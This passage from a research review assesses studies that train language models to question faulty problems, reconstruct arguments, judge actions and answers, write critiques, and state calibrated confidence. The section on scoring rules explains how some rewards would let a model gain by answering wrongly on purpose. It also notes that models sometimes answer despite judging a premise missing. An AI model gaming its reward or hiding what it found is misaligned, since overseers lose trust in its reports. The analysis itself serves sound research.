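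In the coding experiments, the student was also scored before the teacher had said anything about its work. The Mistral student scored 9.5% without training and 10.8% after training on its own best questions, a difference small enough to be chance. After training on questions from the stronger model, it scored 17.9%. That is a real gain in unaided performance, but the student may have learned some of the stronger model's programming knowledge as well as its way of asking questions.

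### False alarms on sound questions

High scores on faulty questions mean little unless false alarms stay low, and three of the five training studies measured them.

| Study and model | Sound questions the model queried, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B reasoning at length, both stages | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reasoning at length, both stages | 0.1% | 3.3% |
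| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, both stages | 0.1% | 12.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, trained on missing details | 0% | 37.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, trained on false claims | 0% | 50% |

The figures for Qiu and colleagues follow from the precision and recall they report on an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems. Their 3-billion-parameter model is the clearest success because it caught more of the incomplete problems and questioned fewer of the complete ones. The heavy penalty for needless requests may have helped.

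The training that penalised every early answer produced the worst results. Its conversations all began with an altered question, so the model had no sound questions from which to learn when to answer at once. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only about eight clear requests, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the rise from no needless questions to three or four out of eight is still a concern.

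Poor training data can also cause false alarms. When Wang and colleagues skipped their filtering before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B's rate of needless requests when answering directly rose from 7.7% to 12.5%. Without the filtering, training probably rewarded the model for querying some problems that were still solvable. Song and colleagues may have had the same trouble, since two of them checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered and judged only 87% to be altered correctly. They didn't report how often their models said "I don't know" to solvable problems. Ambati and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, and their setting always allowed asking for help.

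False alarms also affect capability scores, because a needless query on GSM8K earns no marks. This may be why reinforcement learning alone lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, when reasoning at length, from 94.6% to 92.3%. After this training, the model queried 5% of sound problems and 99% of faulty ones, up from 0.1% and 58%. Its $d'$ rose from about 3.4 to 4.0, so it got better at telling the two apart and didn't just query more often. In 1,000 questions, 100 of them faulty, it would catch 99 of the faulty ones instead of 58, and would query about 45 sound ones instead of one. Most users would probably accept that trade, because answering a needless question takes one short reply, while an invented number may go unnoticed.

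## Training models to judge and criticise answers

A model can learn to examine answers as well as the premises of questions. It can learn to work out what an argument assumes, choose the better of two actions, judge whether a solution is correct or explain what is wrong with it. Most of the tests below contain no faulty questions, so a higher score is less likely to count the trained behaviour twice, as a gain in both alignment and capability.

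### Learning from arguments

The idea is older than today's chat models. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) borrowed it from critical thinking courses, which give students many simple exercises before harder ones. They wrote templates for 71 valid patterns of argument and filled them with family relations, football fans and brands of shampoo. They trained three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters, on the resulting arguments mixed with news stories and books.

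The models also improved on patterns missing from the training data, where accuracy at filling in the last term of a conclusion rose from 21% to 85%. One test prompt was "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes...". The largest model, trained on only three basic patterns that didn't include this one, finished with "is not a philosopher" in all 100 attempts. The untrained model gave that answer twice. The smallest model also gave it twice after the same training, and it often changed the subject.

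Results on other tests were more mixed. Scores rose by 5 to 17 points on the GLUE diagnostics, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a similar test, the two smaller models gained up to 8 points but the largest got worse. Scores did not change on two harder tests: Argument Reasoning Comprehension, where the model picks the unstated premise that an argument relies on, and LogiQA, a set of questions from China's civil service exam. The models also became noticeably worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Betz and colleagues compared them only with models that had no further training, so some of the gains may have come from further training of any kind.

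Ryu, Chu and colleagues revisited the idea with real arguments and much better models in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026). Reconstructing an argument means listing its premises, including the unstated ones, so that the conclusion follows. For example, a debating handbook defends animal experiments by listing the medical breakthroughs they produced. The reconstruction adds the unstated step from "these experiments save human lives" to "we should not ban them".

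They automated this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes a reconstruction and translates it into formal logic. A solver program checks that the conclusion follows and removes premises that no proof needs. Claude then judges whether the list is accurate, complete and free of padding, and tries again if it isn't. The resulting dataset, Arguinas, has 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and language models, with about eight premises each. Around 41% of the premises are unstated.

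The researchers trained base models on the reconstructions and then on each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve judging how good or convincing an argument is. The other four involve deciding whether a conclusion adds anything new to its premises, which unstated premise an argument needs (the test on which scores hadn't changed in 2020), whether a legal argument is correct, and which answer to a logic question is right. The comparison models trained for the same total number of steps, but with a different first stage or none. Averaging the seven published scores gives these changes, relative to training on the tasks alone.

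| First stage of training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The same arguments without reconstructions | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| A language model's free-form analysis of the arguments | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| AAAC, an older reconstruction dataset | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| EntailmentBank, another older dataset | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Arguinas | +3.6 | +2.4 |

These controls are good evidence that neither reading the arguments nor reading someone else's commentary on them was enough. Five of the smaller model's seven gains were statistically significant. The largest, 11.3 points on legal arguments, comes from a test with only 98 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 18.3. On the logic questions, the arguments alone produced 4.2 points of the smaller model's 4.9-point gain, so the reconstructions added little.

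To find out which part of the data mattered, Ryu and colleagues trained the larger model on different subsets and tested it on four tasks. Arguments written by people helped more than those written by language models, and short arguments helped more than long ones. Less faithful reconstructions produced smaller gains. Adding fallacious arguments made the results worse, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments. They suggest the results got worse because the test arguments contain few fallacies. But they trained the model only to lay out fallacious arguments as they stood, not to say what was wrong with them, so the result doesn't show that learning to detect fallacies is harmful.

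The gains were less consistent without the final training on each task. Of two chat models trained only on Arguinas, one improved on five of the seven tasks and the other on six. The 4-billion-parameter chat model got worse on legal arguments, falling from 65.4 to 61.8. Its score before this training was already higher than the 58.5 that the base model of the same size reached after both stages, so the largest gain in the main experiment may partly reflect an ability that ordinary chat training also brings out. All seven tasks are about arguments, and none tests mathematics or coding.

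### Choosing between two actions

An agent that carries out a long task has to judge actions as well as arguments. Developers often train agents by imitation, using supervised fine-tuning on an expert's actions. The agent learns what the expert did but never sees what the expert avoided. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before imitation that teaches the agent to judge actions.

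1. They take one moment from an expert's recording of a task. Suppose the agent is at the sink with a clean spoon that belongs on the dining table, and the expert walks to the table.
2. The untrained model proposes its own action for the same moment, perhaps putting the spoon on the table from across the room. If it proposes what the expert did, they discard the pair.
3. The model in training sees both actions in random order, along with the task and recent events. It reasons in writing and picks one.
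4. An automatic check gives 1 point for the expert's action, 0.1 for another permitted action and −0.5 for an answer without the required tags. Nothing rewards the reasoning itself.
5. GRPO makes the higher-scoring responses more probable.

The model is then trained by imitation and, in the full version, by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task. After training, it acts directly, without being given pairs of actions to compare. The method assumes that the expert's action is the better one, which is usually reasonable because the untrained model is poor at these tasks.

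The researchers tested the method on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, on online shopping and on simulated science experiments. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, and the first two are success rates on household tasks in familiar and new settings. "Critical training" means the stage described above.

| Training | Household, familiar | Household, new | Shopping | Science |
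|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| Critical training, imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning for twice as long | 90.0 | 89.8 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
| Copying the expert's choice from the same pairs, imitation, reinforcement learning | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
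| Critical training without written reasoning, imitation, reinforcement learning | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Critical training, imitation, reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

The clearest gain is in science, where critical training added 11 points and longer imitation training brought no improvement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of passes through the data but not the same amount of computation. Critical training uses more because the model generates eight responses to every example, which imitation training doesn't require.

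Longer reinforcement learning made the model worse, so it is a weak baseline. Compared with shorter reinforcement learning, critical training added between 0.7 and 4.1 points. The 1.9-point gain on familiar household tasks amounts to fewer than three of the 140 test episodes. The gains were often larger in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where the science score rose from 12.4 to 21.7 with the full version.

The controls that used the same pairs suggest that some of the benefit comes from the pairs, whatever the training method. One control, which trained the model to copy the expert's choice, did best on new household tasks. Another, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one without reinforcement learning. It came within 1.4 points of critical training on both shopping and science tasks.

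### From household tasks to mathematics

*Agentic Critical Training* claims that training Qwen3-8B to judge actions in ALFWorld's household tasks also made it better at mathematics and science. The model had practised only on those tasks and had not yet been trained by imitation. It had the highest average score of any version tested on MATH-500 and on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
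|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.60% | 42.93% |
| Untrained, prompted to reason step by step | 86.93% | 51.52% |
| Imitation | 87.00% | 44.61% |
| Early Experience (imitation plus written reflections) | 86.86% | 51.85% |
| Agent-R (imitation of corrected mistakes) | 86.53% | 52.86% |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning | 87.07% | 52.36% |
| Critical training | 87.73% | 53.37% |

Critical training should be compared with the untrained model prompted to reason. It scored 0.80 points higher on MATH-500, a difference of four questions, and 1.85 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of fewer than four. Changing the prompt had already raised the untrained model's score by more than 8 points on each benchmark.

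Each score averages three tests of the same trained model, so it leaves out variation between training runs. Even the three tests of the prompted, untrained model had a standard deviation of 1.89 points on GPQA-Diamond, slightly more than the whole gain.

Imitation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 6.91 points, or about 14 questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying short, action-heavy recordings disrupted the model's reasoning, and they show one case where it rambled for 38,000 characters before guessing. This is some evidence that imitation on narrow data can be harmful and that critical training avoids the harm, but avoiding that harm does not show that critical training improves capability.

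The researchers didn't run the controls for data and training length on these two tests, so we don't know whether copying the expert's choice, or longer training of another kind, would have done as well. Imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning came within about a point on both. There are also no mathematics or science scores for the finished agent, which is trained by imitation after critical training and might lose what it gained. The result is worth following up, but so far it is a difference of a few questions in one training run.

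### Judging one's own answers

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more direct link between judging and solving. The model attempts mathematics problems and a program marks the answers. The model then gets a problem together with one of its own answers and has to say whether the answer is correct. It earns a reward for a correct verdict and nothing for solving the problem. The researchers balance correct and incorrect answers, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict, and they drop problems that the model never solves.

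They compared this with ordinary training on the same problems, which rewards the model for correct answers. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps. The first two columns of scores are averages over six mathematics tests. The other columns show how often each model correctly judged solutions from a different model.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Solving, trained to answer | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
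|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. In the two smaller models, training to solve problems did not improve judgement, leaving it unchanged in one and making it worse in the other. Chen and colleagues call this an asymmetry, but it nearly disappears in the 7-billion-parameter model, where training to solve problems improved judgement by 4.4 points and training to judge improved it by 5.0.

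The smallest model started below 50%, which is worse than chance on a two-way choice. Some of its 17-point gain may come from learning how to give a verdict at all, which solving problems wouldn't teach it. This may explain part of the asymmetry.

There is also a fairly simple explanation for why learning to judge answers helps a model solve problems. To decide whether James runs 180 metres a week, for example, the model's surest method is to work out the answer, 540, and compare. A reward for correct verdicts therefore also rewards correct mathematics. The improvements in judging and solving would still share a cause, but that would not mean that a general habit of doubt improves reasoning.

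A bigger problem is that the main results leave out the untrained models' scores. Matching answer training means little if answer training itself achieved little. A separate experiment with the smallest model does include an untrained version, and scores each version on the most common of several answers. Training to judge improved on the untrained model by only about 3 points. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the one trained to answer 54.2% and the one trained to judge 55.2%. On Olympiad problems, the scores were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%.

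The largest model may not have improved at all. It scored 74.7% on MATH-500 after learning to judge and 70.9% after learning to answer. In their study of clarifying questions, Zhao and colleagues measured the same model at 76.0% before any training, but they used different prompts and marking, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The model trained to judge also wrote only about a quarter as much as the one trained to answer. Perhaps judging practice left its way of solving problems mostly unchanged, while answer training made its solutions longer without making them much better.

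There is better evidence that the training taught error correction. The researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes much more often than the untrained model, and the model trained to answer did so only slightly more often.

Alternating between answering and judging practice worked best, beating answer training alone by 2.5 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the middle one and 1.4 in the largest. Both methods used the same number of training steps, but judging practice adds computation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only mathematics, so the study doesn't show whether learning to judge mathematical answers helps with anything else.

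### Writing critiques

Models can be trained to write critiques, which explain what went wrong in an answer instead of giving a one-word verdict. For *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) collected 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach smaller models to reproduce the critiques. At test time, the models only answered questions. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests.

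| What the model learned to reproduce | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

The last two rows are the best comparison because they use the same questions and the same teacher. Training on critiques beat training on answers in all three models. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2% when trained on shorter critiques, against 50.4% when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

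Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Training it on critiques raised its score on the MATH test here from 55.4% to 80.2%. Training it on GPT-4o's plain answers instead raised the score to 73.2%, so about 18 of the 25 points could be gained without critiques.

It's doubtful that the models became good critics. When Wang, Yue and Chen had them criticise and revise their own answers, they did consistently worse than when they answered directly. They missed real errors and objected to correct solutions. The teacher made mistakes too, in about 20% of a sample of 50 critiques. Critiques may have helped mostly because they contain a lot of worked mathematics.

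Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) retested the method in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. They were promoting a rival method, so they had some reason to find faults, but they largely confirmed the scores of the released Qwen2.5-Math-7B model. It averaged 48.9% on five tests in their retest, against 50.2% in the original paper.

The advantage over copying answers did not extend to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a larger Llama model as the teacher, training on its critiques raised the mathematics average from 41.3% to 41.5%, while training on its answers raised it to 43.7%. Training on the original GPT-4o critiques raised it to 43.5%. The GPT-4o critiques also raised the average on three broader tests of science and reasoning from 29.9% to 36.4%, more than the Llama teacher's answers did. So the quality of the critiques matters a lot, and the benefit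 depends on the model that learns from them.

In the rival method, the student sees its own flawed answer together with a critique and learns to produce the teacher's corrected answer, without ever having to write a critique itself. This training raised the Llama model's mathematics average to 46.9%. The researchers also ran something close to a sham group, in which they changed only the critiques and kept the questions, flawed answers and corrected answers the same.

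| Critique shown during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same generic sentence every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| A real critique of an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

Accurate criticism did best on all three tests, over three random seeds. The gap was 1.5 points on MATH-500, and the other two tests have only 40 and 30 questions. Accuracy seems to matter, but most of what the student learned here came from the corrected answers.

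Critiques can also help models that already reason at length. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had four such models criticise their own solutions, then trained them on the critiques that reached the right conclusion. They trained copies on equal amounts of the models' own correct solutions. No stronger teacher was involved, which removes one obvious source of new knowledge. The models trained on critiques scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than the copies trained on solutions, averaged over three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond. On GPQA-Diamond, the only test outside mathematics, two models ended slightly above their untrained scores, one level and one slightly below.

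Two of the models received further reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o scored the quality of their reflections. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 47.1% to 57.0%, although the training problems were all mathematical. This is one of the larger apparent transfers from practice at judging answers. But the main comparison doesn't include a copy of that model trained for as long with an ordinary correctness reward, and GPT-4o's scores may have given the model information beyond the quality of its reflections.

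*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compared critiques with corrections for training agents. One group of agents learned to predict an expert's critiques of their mistakes, without training on the right actions for those steps. Another group trained on the right actions without the critiques. The first group did better in every combination of model and environment. The result is useful because an agent can't succeed by copying a critique as easily as it can by copying a correction.

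### Alignment went mostly unmeasured

The studies of basic argument patterns, argument reconstruction, critical training and self-verification provide evidence, of varying strength, that training an epistemic skill can improve capability on other tasks. They included no tests of honesty, sycophancy or safety, so they don't show a joint gain in capability and alignment.

Critique Fine-Tuning comes closest to having alignment results, because it has been tested on following instructions, which is part of doing what users intend. The results are mixed. Wang, Yue and Chen found that training on critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 26.6% to 33.5%. But the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any training on questions and replies might have helped, and training on GPT-4o's plain answers raised the score to 32.5%.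 Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained a Llama model that already followed instructions well on the same critiques, and its score fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. They blame the training format, which teaches a model to write critiques when users want answers.

The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.0% to 53.5%. *Safetywashing* found that TruthfulQA scores closely track general capability, so even a rise would have been weak evidence of honesty. Training this model on GPT-4o's critiques slightly improved its reasoning, left its truthfulness about the same and made it much worse at following instructions.

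One experiment in *Agentic Critical Training* has some bearing on alignment, although its purpose was different. Liu and colleagues gave the model 400 new pairs of household actions and inserted a plausible but wrong argument into its reasoning, as if the model had written it. The untrained model followed the argument 82% of the time, compared with 28% after critical training. A model that can resist a bad argument might also be less sycophantic, but the experiment did not test this, because it included no user whose opinion the model could defer to.

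In the same experiment, the trained model chose the expert's action 86.5% of the time when it could reason freely and 80.75% when it had to choose at once. The untrained model did so about 45% of the time either way. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on written reasoning, and the model may have resisted the bad argument because it had learned which household actions experts prefer. Testing it with wrong arguments about unfamiliar subjects would help to show whether it had also learned to judge arguments.

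It would be easy to test whether models that check their own answers are honest about what they find. A model that judges its answer to be wrong can warn the user or give the answer anyway, as some reasoning models did when they noticed a missing premise. Chen and colleagues' models already produce both an answer and a verdict on it, so researchers would only need to ask them ordinary questions and count how often they give an answer they would mark as wrong.

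## Training models to state calibrated confidence and update beliefs

A model that has learned to check its answers may still not report how uncertain it is. Training it to state calibrated confidence addresses this directly, and is the only kind of epistemic training supported by a theorem, which shows that under a suitable reward a model never has to give up accuracy to be calibrated. Researchers have also tested such rewards on subjects unrelated to the training data, measuring accuracy and calibration in the same models. Studies of how models update their beliefs have used test tasks closer to the training tasks.

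A reward for correctness alone favours guessing over abstaining, and it also gives a model no incentive to state calibrated confidence. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.3 whether the model presents it as a guess or as a fact.

### A reward for both accuracy and honesty

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model write an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule is a penalty $S(q,c)$. It is proper if a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct minimises its expected penalty by stating $q = p$.

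The Brier score, $(q-c)^2$, is proper. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on the stated confidence, and that term is zero when $q = p$. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.16 if the model states 80% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

The calibration reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier score:

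$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The expected value of $c$ is $p$, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p^2$ on average if the model states that probability honestly. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, or −0.40 if the model claims certainty. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

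The reward must include correctness because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration allowed this.

Adding a correctness reward doesn't rescue every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score charges $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so an honest answer would earn

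$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model states 0% confidence, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly stated at 50% confidence, scores $0.5 - 0.69$, or about −0.19, on average. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The general condition is that $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ must never exceed the reward for a correct answer. For the Brier score this difference is $1 - 2p$, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If a correct answer were worth 5 instead of 1, a surely wrong answer would earn a higher expected reward only when the best answer had less than about a 2% chance of being correct, but no finite reward eliminates such cases.

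### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem identifies the best reply to a question. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that reply, or that a model calibrated on one subject will be calibrated on another, where it may be unable to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect a capability gain, because the calibration reward and a correctness-only reward both favour the most probable answer. The theorem shows that the alignment tax can be zero. A negative tax would have to come from something else, such as a habit of careful reasoning that the calibration reward happens to strengthen.

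The calibration reward might even make it harder for a model to learn the best reply. If a correct answer and a wrong one state the same confidence $q$, the correct one earns $2q$ more under the calibration reward, but always 1 more under a correctness-only reward. At 10% confidence, the calibration reward's difference is only 0.2. A model that is rightly unsure about hard problems may therefore learn less from its occasional successes. GRPO often rescales rewards within each group of answers, which would partly compensate, but Damani and colleagues left out that step.

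### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems.

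They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. The "other subjects" were trivia, common sense, science, and whichever of mathematics or HotpotQA the model had not trained on. These covered six datasets after HotpotQA training and five after mathematics training.

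| Training | Accuracy, trained subject | Calibration error, trained subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: untrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
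| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: supervised warm-up, then calibration reward | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On the trained subjects, the results are close to what the theorem allows. The calibration reward removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The improvement in calibration also transferred to other subjects, where the calibration reward roughly halved the error, while correctness-only training left calibration slightly worse than before any training.

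A model can achieve low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time. The calibration reward is higher if the model also gives correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, and the trained model learned to do this. After training on HotpotQA with this reward, a correct answer on the other subjects had a 68% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 54% for the untrained model and 50%, or chance, after correctness-only training.

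The 56.2% accuracy on other subjects is the only result here that looks like a capability gain. It is 2.3 points higher than with correctness-only training and 2.9 points higher than the untrained model's accuracy. Damani and colleagues cautiously describe accuracy as maintained or slightly improved. The six datasets contain nearly 10,000 questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap, but variation between training runs could. After mathematics training, the model trained with the calibration reward scored 1.6 points lower on other subjects than the model trained only for correctness. Because the two differences are small and in opposite directions, they are poor evidence that honest confidence makes a model better at unrelated tasks.

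Written reflection doesn't explain the 2.3 points either. The prompt asked the model to analyse its uncertainty only after answering, before it stated a confidence. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this analysis, accuracy on other subjects was 56.5%, and calibration error rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.46 to 0.39. Most of the improvement in honesty therefore came from the reward.

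The supervised warm-up is a clear case of an alignment tax. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an uncertainty analysis from DeepSeek-R1. The model then had the lowest calibration error, but it was 4 points less accurate on other subjects than the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made it forget some of what it knew.

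Calibration did help capability more directly. If a model answers the same question several times, a program can choose the final answer by majority vote or by giving more weight to answers the model was more confident in. Weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting on average across seven datasets. Honest confidence therefore improves the system's final answers even if the model is no better at any single attempt. A competitor would have a commercial reason to keep this kind of honesty, but only for confidence the system uses internally.

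### When calibration doesn't transfer

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) found a case where training with the Brier score did not improve calibration on a new subject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, with the answers fixed in advance, and rewarded only its estimates of how likely those answers were to be wrong. Calibration error fell from 42.0% to 15.7% on trivia but rose slightly, from 32.2% to 33.3%, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

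Yet the model had become better at telling its correct mathematical answers from its wrong ones. The chance that it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% to 67%. Its confidence levels were still inaccurate, and it may have learned the typical error rate for trivia and applied it to mathematics, where the error rate was different.

A different target worked much better. Jenane and colleagues had the untrained model answer each training question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used some questions with known answers to convert this spread into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for matching it. Calibration error fell to 7.2% on trivia and 3.2% on GSM8K. This target may have worked better because the spread of several answers is a less noisy signal of the model's uncertainty about a question than a single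 right-or-wrong mark.

Because the answers were fixed, this training could not make them better or worse. The researchers stored the new skill in a small set of added parameters that a developer can switch on after the model has answered. This adds honest confidence with little downside, but it can't improve the model's reasoning. Anyone who argues that calibration and problem-solving share a cause has to explain how training could so easily improve one without changing the other.

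### RL-ARC and a wider retest

In October 2026, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retested the calibration reward on three models and added a second kind of confidence. Besides its confidence in the answer, $c_a$, the model states how confident it is that its reasoning is sound, $c_r$. RL-ARC starts from Damani and colleagues' reward and subtracts

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \text{ if the answer is correct,} \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

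The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has low confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

When both penalties are used, the model's best policy is no longer to report its true chances. Suppose both weights are 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right. The best reply then states 40% confidence in the answer ($c_a$) and 20% in the reasoning ($c_r$). The second penalty lowers $c_r$, and the first then lowers $c_a$ too. Either penalty alone would leave the best $c_a$ at 50%. This understatement may still be useful in practice, since trained models tend to be overconfident on new tasks.

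Lee and Lee tested each model on subjects outside its training. The table gives average accuracy. The Llama-8B version used here had already been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and training data | Untrained | Correctness only | Calibration reward | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
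| Llama-8B, mathematics | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 45.4% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |

In the last three rows, correctness-only training made the models worse at other subjects, and both calibration methods reduced the damage. The calibration reward never beat the untrained model in these rows, and RL-ARC beat it by at most 0.2 points. In the first row, all the training helped, and correctness-only training helped most. So on unrelated tasks, the calibration methods mostly helped the models keep abilities they already had. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that learning to be honest about confidence creates new ability.

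Damani and colleagues' most promising result also does not recur in the HotpotQA row. They found that the model's accuracy on other subjects was 2.9 points higher than before training, but in this retest it was 1.8 points lower. The studies used different test sets, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a general improvement in reasoning should have appeared in both.

On the subjects the models had trained on, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by 2.0, 0.6, 7.4 and 1.6 points, in the order of the table. The theorem doesn't require such a drop, so it must come from training that stops short of the best policy. RL-ARC reduced the drop to between 0.3 and 2.8 points. It also had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, between 0.16 and 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for the calibration reward and 0.48 to 0.60 for correctness-only training. The improvement in honesty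 is much more consistent across these models than any change in accuracy.

### Confidence that grows during reasoning

A model can also become confident too early, settling on an answer before it has worked anything out and then writing reasoning to justify it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues detect this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) by cutting the reasoning off at several points and asking the model for an answer each time. If the early answers match the final one, the rest of the reasoning probably made little difference.

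On a test of common sense, responses that settled on an answer early contained 2.8 times as many logical flaws as those where confidence grew. On three other tests, of science, law and multi-step reasoning, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3. Another language model identified the flaws.

Their training method, progressive confidence shaping, adds a term to GRPO:

1. The model writes a complete response to a problem.
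2. The researchers cut its reasoning at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sample ten quick answers at each point.
3. They record the share of quick answers that are correct at each point.
4. They multiply the six shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, add the results, and subtract the total, times a constant, from the response's advantage.

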